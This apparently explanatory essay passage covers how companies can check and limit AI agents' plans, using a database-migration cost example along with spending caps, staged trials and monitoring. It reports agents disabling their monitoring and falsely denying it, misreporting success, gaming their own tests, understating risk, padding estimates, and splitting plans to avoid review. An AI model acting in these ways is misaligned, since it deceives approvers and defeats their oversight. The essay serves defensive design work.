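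In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and a larger group described a broader design, "Scientist AI", that would explain observations and answer questions about them without pursuing goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail that rejects an agent's action when the predicted probability of harm is too high. Because it would gain nothing from approval, it would have no reason to understate costs or risks. But the paper is a research plan. A forecaster without a motive can also still be wrong, as the Pentagon's cost office was. Developers would have to compare its predictions with outcomes, and they would again have no outcomes for the plans it blocked.

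### Training on the overseer's judgement

The proposals above check an agent's forecast when it submits a plan. The training method MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) instead changes what the agent learns beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, introduced it in 2025. Shah had previously debated approval-seeking agents with Turner.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens all the steps that led to it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step and benefit from it several steps later. For example, it might switch off the monitoring that would record an outage and then migrate the database carelessly. Under MONA, the reward for each step depends on how good an overseer expects that step to be, including its likely consequences, and not on later results. The agent gets no reward for switching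 off the monitoring unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea at the time.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, and it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the model got no credit in the first step for passing the tests later, and it didn't learn to write easy ones. Farquhar and colleagues found similar results when a model could pass hidden information to its next step, and when a simulated robot could block the camera watching it.

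MONA replaces the observed result with the overseer's forecast, so it would suit plan approval only if the overseer estimated costs and risks independently. If the overseer believes whatever risk the agent states in its plan, a low figure earns approval immediately, and training reinforces stating low figures. MONA doesn't claim to prevent tricks like this, which succeed within a single step. The agent also can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to foresee its value, whereas ordinary training might discover it from the results.

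### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

A reviewer helps much less if it is similar to the agent that proposed the plan. Suppose the agent overlooks a serious hazard in 30 percent of the plans that contain one, and the reviewer is equally fallible. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the hazard in 9 percent of those plans. If the reviewer misses 80 percent of the hazards that the agent missed, both miss it in 24 percent, so the review only reduces missed hazards from 30 percent to 24 percent.

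Developers have practical reasons to use related models, and Anthropic's classifier is a version of Claude. Models from different companies may also be too similar, since the three in the coding experiment often agreed on wrong predictions. Even people and models can overlook the same things. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5 percent) that the classifier had missed.

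The same applies to forecasts of cost. If two estimates each have a typical error of 2,000 dollars and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 1,400 dollars. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is still about 1,900 dollars. Zero-sum scoring doesn't penalise shared mistakes either.

Using a different model helps only if the mistake comes from the model. If a configuration file wrongly labels the live database as a test copy, every reviewer that relies on the file will underestimate the risk. A weaker model that checked whether customers were connected to the database would be more useful than a stronger one that read the file again. Approvers should therefore look for reviewers that use different evidence, not just reviewers from different developers.

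Past results are a good source of such evidence, because a misleading file cannot change them. Oxford Global Projects suggests treating a gap between the reference class and a project's own risk assessment as a sign that the project may not understand its risks. An approver could do the same when an agent puts the risk of an outage at 2 percent but 10 percent of similar migrations have caused one. The agent may have a good explanation, such as a tested backup system that the earlier migrations lacked. The approver should then test the backup, because the explanation comes from the agent that wants its plan approved.

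## Limiting what an approval permits

Good records and independent reviewers make forecasts more accurate, but an approver may still rely on a wrong one. An approval can reduce the damage by making the forecast binding, so that the agent may spend only what it estimated and use only the systems it named, and needs new approval for anything more.

Limits work for money and systems, because software can count spending and block access. They don't work for a probability, since nothing stops a plan with a stated risk of 5 percent from having a true risk of 10 percent. But the approver can limit the damage from an outage, which matters more for the database migration than an exact probability.

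### The migration with a rollback

The agent forecasts a cost of 5,000 dollars and a 5 percent risk of an outage, which gives the migration a net value of +2,500 dollars. The company's records show that similar migrations cost 40 percent more than forecast on average, and that 12 percent of them caused outages. With those figures, the net value is:

10,000 − 7,000 − (0.12 × 50,000) = −3,000 dollars

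The approver should reject this plan. But suppose the company can pay 500 dollars for a *rollback*, a way of returning to the earlier state. Here, that means keeping the old database up to date so that the company can switch back to it. An outage would then cost 10,000 dollars instead of 50,000:

10,000 − 7,000 − 500 − (0.12 × 10,000) = +1,300 dollars

| Figures used | Without rollback | With rollback |
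|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast (5,000 dollars, 5%) | +2,500 dollars | +4,000 dollars |
| True values (6,000 dollars, 10%) | −1,000 dollars | +2,500 dollars |
| Past migrations (7,000 dollars, 12%) | −3,000 dollars | +1,300 dollars |

With the rollback, the migration is worth doing on all three sets of figures, whereas without it the decision depends on whose figures the approver believes. At a cost of 7,000 dollars, the plan without a rollback is worth doing only if the outage risk is below 6 percent. The rollback raises that limit to 25 percent, so the approver needs only a very rough idea of the risk to make the right decision.

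The rollback's cost and effect are also forecasts, probably the agent's, but the company can test them before any customer depends on the result by rolling back a copy of the system and timing it. If a failed rollback means losing the full 50,000 dollars, the rollback has to work in about three out of four outages for the plan to break even. A rollback also can't recall leaked records or emails that customers have already received.

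### Terms that software can enforce

Software can enforce a plan only if the plan is specific. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a design in which a plan lists the capabilities each step needs and the step's expected side effects. A plan for the migration might state that the agent will read the old database, write to the new one and edit one configuration file. It would also give ranges for the cost and the outage risk.

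The company can then grant only those three permissions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving the agent only the tools for its current step, so an agent that is copying records couldn't delete them. Agents often choose tools with more privileges than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30 percent of the time.

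Permissions can match a plan exactly and still be too broad if a less intrusive plan would work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares two plans for preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the first achieves the same result with less disclosure. An approver who sees only the second plan cannot know this.

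An approval can also lose its limits when software translates it into permissions. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service would then accept a message to Bob. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers, which avoids this by tying each approval to one exact command and making it expire. The approver also sees a preview of what the command would change. A migration may involve thousands of commands, so its approval would have to cover types of operation on named databases instead.

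### Caps on spending

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team found out when it received a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan propose separate limits on tokens, calls, time and money, and a run ends as soon as it reaches any of them. If an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than its own.

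Ye and Tan report that eight widely used frameworks for building agents all let developers limit the number of steps and the running time, but that none had a built-in cost budget. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, Claude Code can limit spending and turns only in print mode, which runs a request without an interactive session. Users who approve a plan during an interactive session therefore can't attach these limits to it.

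Earlier research cited by Ye and Tan found that models often exceed tight budgets, so telling an agent to stay within a budget isn't enough. Software outside the agent has to enforce the cap. The cap also has to cover everything the agent can buy, because a limit on the model's own usage doesn't restrict what the agent spends on rented servers.

Capping spending at the agent's own forecast of 5,000 dollars would probably stop the migration before it was finished. The company should expect to spend 7,500 dollars, including the rollback. It could release that much and hold another 1,300 dollars in reserve, as Norwegian ministries withhold a reserve from the agencies that build roads. The migration is no longer worth doing if it costs more than 8,800 dollars in total.

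A spending cap discourages low forecasts only if the agent loses something by reaching it. If the approver always releases more money, the agent can still use a low forecast to get the plan approved and renegotiate later.

### Trials and stages

An agent may have to inspect a system before it knows what a plan requires. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest approving limited exploration first and asking for a separate decision on the work itself. The company could divide the migration like this:

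| Stage | Money released | Customers affected | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate a copy and test the rollback | 1,500 dollars | None | Records match and switching back works |
| Move 1 percent of customers | 1,000 dollars | 1 percent | A week without errors |
| Move everyone else | 5,000 dollars | All | Separate approval to delete the old database |

A trial needs more records to reliably reveal rarer faults. If a fault corrupts one record in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 63 percent chance of including a corrupted one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. Someone other than the agent should choose the sample, because the agent could improve its chances of being allowed to continue by picking easy records.

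A copy can't reveal problems that arise only when customers use the database, so the second stage involves real customers. If losses are proportional to the number of customers affected, an outage at that stage causes a hundredth of the loss it would cause in a full migration. But a fault that brings down a service shared by all customers would cause the same loss at either point.

The +1,300 dollars doesn't include any benefit from these trials, because the company has no record of how many outages they prevent. Counting that benefit would probably make the plan look better.

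### Forecasts that change during the work

The approver should also specify when the agent must stop and ask again. For the migration, the agent would stop if the expected total cost rose above 8,800 dollars or if it needed a system not named in the plan. The cost limit works only if someone updates the forecast as the work goes on.

Agents' own updates are of limited use as a warning. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested tended to underestimate what they still needed, and in failed runs they mostly recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping whenever a model called its task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

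The researchers obtained these forecasts by questioning models about recorded runs, so answering "impossible" had no consequences for the agent. An agent rewarded for finishing might give that answer less often if doing so would end its work.

Software can instead forecast the cost without asking the agent. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained small statistical models on recorded runs. The study used 11,712 runs by six language models in total. TokenCast updates its forecast after every call to the language model. It estimates how much text each part of the run adds for later calls to reread.

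TokenCast's average error before the work began was about 2 percent larger than the best competing method's, but its updates during the work had errors 28 percent smaller than the best competitor's. For GPT-5.4 on software problems, the average error fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 during the run. As a share of the remaining tokens, it fell only from 30 to 28 percent, so the updates made the total more certain mainly because less work remained.

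TokenCast's ranges were much more reliable than the agents' own. The ranges were meant to contain the actual figure 90 percent of the time. Before the run started, TokenCast's did so in 82 percent of cases and the agents' in 53 percent. During the run, the rates were 91 and 77 percent.

Ouyang and colleagues then replayed 288 coding runs with seven different budgets, stopping a run once its spending plus its forecast remaining cost exceeded the budget. This used 21 percent fewer tokens than letting runs continue until the budget ran out, and just as many runs finished. Savings ranged from 35 percent with the tightest budget to 8 percent with the loosest. The replay didn't measure whether the finished runs had solved their problems.

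Using the agent's own forecasts for the same purpose failed. The agent used about 166,000 tokens per run on forecasting and 134,000 on the work, and fewer runs finished.

TokenCast needs local records, much as a reference class does. On an unfamiliar type of task, its updates had errors 47 percent larger than the agent's own, but after training on 20 tasks of that type, its errors were 15 percent smaller than the agent's. It also forecasts only tokens, which would be a small part of the migration's cost and would not indicate the risk of an outage.

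An agent might also learn to influence such a forecast. One of the most important inputs to TokenCast's updates is the number of items left on the agent's plan. An agent trained to avoid being stopped could keep that list short.

### An outcome record that the agent can't edit

The 40 percent and 12 percent figures in the migration example come from a record of past forecasts and results. The agent should have no part in writing that record. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that removed a monitor while migrating a program, then falsely told the user it hadn't.

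Even rare false reports can affect a decision. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions. If 10 percent of migrations cause an outage and an agent hides an outage in 2 percent of all its migrations, the recorded risk will be 8 percent. At the true cost of 6,000 dollars and without a rollback, that difference raises the migration's apparent net value from −1,000 dollars to zero, which is just enough for approval.

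The company can store each forecast when the agent submits it and take the actual results from sources the agent can't change, such as invoices, outage monitoring and customer complaints. The record should stay open long enough to include damage that people discover months later.

Caps also make it harder to record costs accurately. If a migration stops at its limit of 7,500 dollars, finishing it would have cost more. Recording 7,500 dollars as its cost would make future migrations look too cheap, and leaving the migration out of the record would be worse. The record should list the full cost as at least 7,500 dollars. It should also count an outage even if a rollback prevented most of the damage, because the next plan may not have a rollback.

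### Padded ranges

An agent can avoid reaching its limits by giving very wide ranges. Suppose the migration's cost follows a bell curve with an average of 6,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 1,000. An honest agent would give a 90 percent range of about 4,360 to 7,640 dollars. A range of 3,000 to 12,000 would almost never be wrong, but its upper end is too high to be a useful limit.

An agent can pad its estimate without penalty if the approver judges the plan by the middle of the range and sets the cap at the top. The approver should therefore use the same figure for both. If the cap is 12,000 dollars, then 12,000 dollars is also the cost to compare with the benefit, and the plan fails that comparison.

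A score can also penalise wide ranges. Ouyang and colleagues use the *interval score*. For a 90 percent range, this is the width of the range plus 20 times any distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The honest range scores about 4,100 on average and the padded one about 9,000. As with the other scoring rules, this works only if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains from extra room.

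Training can also teach a model to pad its estimates even when it has no incentive to get plans approved. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model to give wide ranges, the ranges contained the true figure more than 90 percent of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 170 percent.

### One risky plan in many small pieces

A company may let agents carry out small plans without review, such as any plan with an expected loss below 500 dollars. Under that rule, the migration without a rollback requires review because its expected outage loss is 6,000 dollars. But if the agent submits it as 20 separate plans with equal risks, each has about a 0.64 percent chance of causing the outage, or an expected loss of about 320 dollars, so none of them requires review.

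This can happen without any intent to deceive. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that is allowed to buy one item delegates the purchase to two other agents. Each stays within its own limit of one, but together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared count, from which an agent must reserve an item before buying it.

The same idea works for risk if the limit applies to the database instead of each plan. With a total allowance of 1,500 dollars in expected losses per month, the fifth piece of the migration would trigger a review. But unrelated, harmless work on the database also uses up the allowance.

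Some combinations of actions are dangerous even if each action is harmless on its own. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule that prevents an agent from both reading finance documents and writing to an externally shared folder in the same session. An agent could still do both in separate sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had begun monitoring whole sequences of actions after incidents with a long-running model. This could catch combinations that no rule describes, but it relies on the monitor to recognise that a sequence is becoming dangerous.

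### Harms that the plan has no place for

An approval form that covers only cost, outages and deleted data has no place to report that a migration will discard records an auditor will need. Permissions that restrict the agent to the systems named in its plan give some protection against harms nobody thought of, but they don't prevent harm from actions the plan requires.

Permissions also depend on an accurate description of each tool. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. An old approval would then allow a disclosure that nobody considered.

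The trial can reveal some of these harms if someone compares everything that changed with what the plan said would change. Any unexpected difference should lead to a new decision, even if nobody can say whether it is harmful. This comparison catches only effects that leave a trace in the company's systems. If an agent orders cheaper parts from a factory that pollutes a river, the purchase will look as planned. Someone also has to ask who else the plan affects, and starting on a small scale reduces the damage if the answer is wrong.

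### Stopping in a damaging state

A spending cap can leave a database half moved, so the agent should work in batches that each leave the database usable. Suppose a batch can cost up to $600 and undoing the migration costs $900. The software should then block a new batch once less than $1,500 remains.

Other safety measures can also stop the work at a bad moment. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor detects a problem, and that stopping the request doesn't undo the action. There is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so the company needs a way to restore the database without the agent.

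Undo functions in agent products can reverse only some of an agent's changes. Claude Code saves checkpoints that a user can return to, but Anthropic warns that they don't track files changed by shell commands. A migration run from the command line would therefore need its own backup.

A request that times out may still have succeeded, so an agent that repeats it could copy the same orders twice. Zhou and Zhang advise checking with the service before trying again, and treating the money as spent until the answer is clear.

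AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a safe default if no approver responds in time, typically blocking the operation. Blocking is sensible before a database migration begins. Halfway through, the safe default may be to finish the current batch or switch back to the old database, and the approver should choose between these in advance.

### Money already spent

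Staged approval gives the company several chances to stop, but each stage makes stopping less attractive. Suppose the trial costs 1,500 dollars and shows that the total will be 9,500. With an expected outage loss of 1,200, the migration as a whole loses 700 dollars. But the 1,500 is gone whatever the company does, and finishing is worth:

10,000 − 8,000 − 1,200 = +800 dollars

If those figures are right, the company should continue with a plan it would have rejected at the start. This is why an agent can succeed by asking for more budget halfway.

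The approver should therefore be at least as sceptical of the revised forecast as of the first one. The gain disappears if the remaining work costs 10 percent more than the agent now expects. Past migrations cost 40 percent more than first forecast. Forecasts made after a trial may be more accurate, so the record should track them separately.

Keeping the first stages cheap also helps, because less money is then gone when better information arrives. So does leaving irreversible steps until last.

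### More decisions than people can review

These limits create more decisions for approvers. If a plan has four limits and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being exceeded, about 19 percent of plans will exceed at least one and need another decision. A company with 200 plans a week would have about 37 extra decisions a week, plus the planned ones between stages. Approvers who face too many requests may approve them out of habit, as the testers in Anthropic's study seem to have done.

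AWS warns that sending every action to a person for approval leads to rubber-stamping, and recommends reserving review for decisions where human judgement changes the result. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sorts actions by type and environment. Under its scheme, agents don't need approval to read data in any environment or to make most changes in a development environment. Changes to live systems require approval, and the software blocks deletions there entirely.

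AWS also allows standing approvals for routine operations, provided they cover a specific command or resource and the company can revoke them. It advises against letting a language model decide which requests need review if the model reads the untrusted material the request is based on, because that material could lead it to classify a dangerous request as safe. Fixed rules avoid this problem, but they can't detect risks that depend on the situation, such as the risk that a routine configuration change will disconnect a hospital.

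The company could also decide which plans to review based on how much loss a review might prevent. If a careful review takes 25 dollars' worth of time, it pays for itself when it has at least a 1 in 40 chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 dollars. A rollback makes review less urgent because it cuts the migration's expected outage loss from 6,000 dollars to 1,200. Approvers can then spend more time on plans that nobody can undo.
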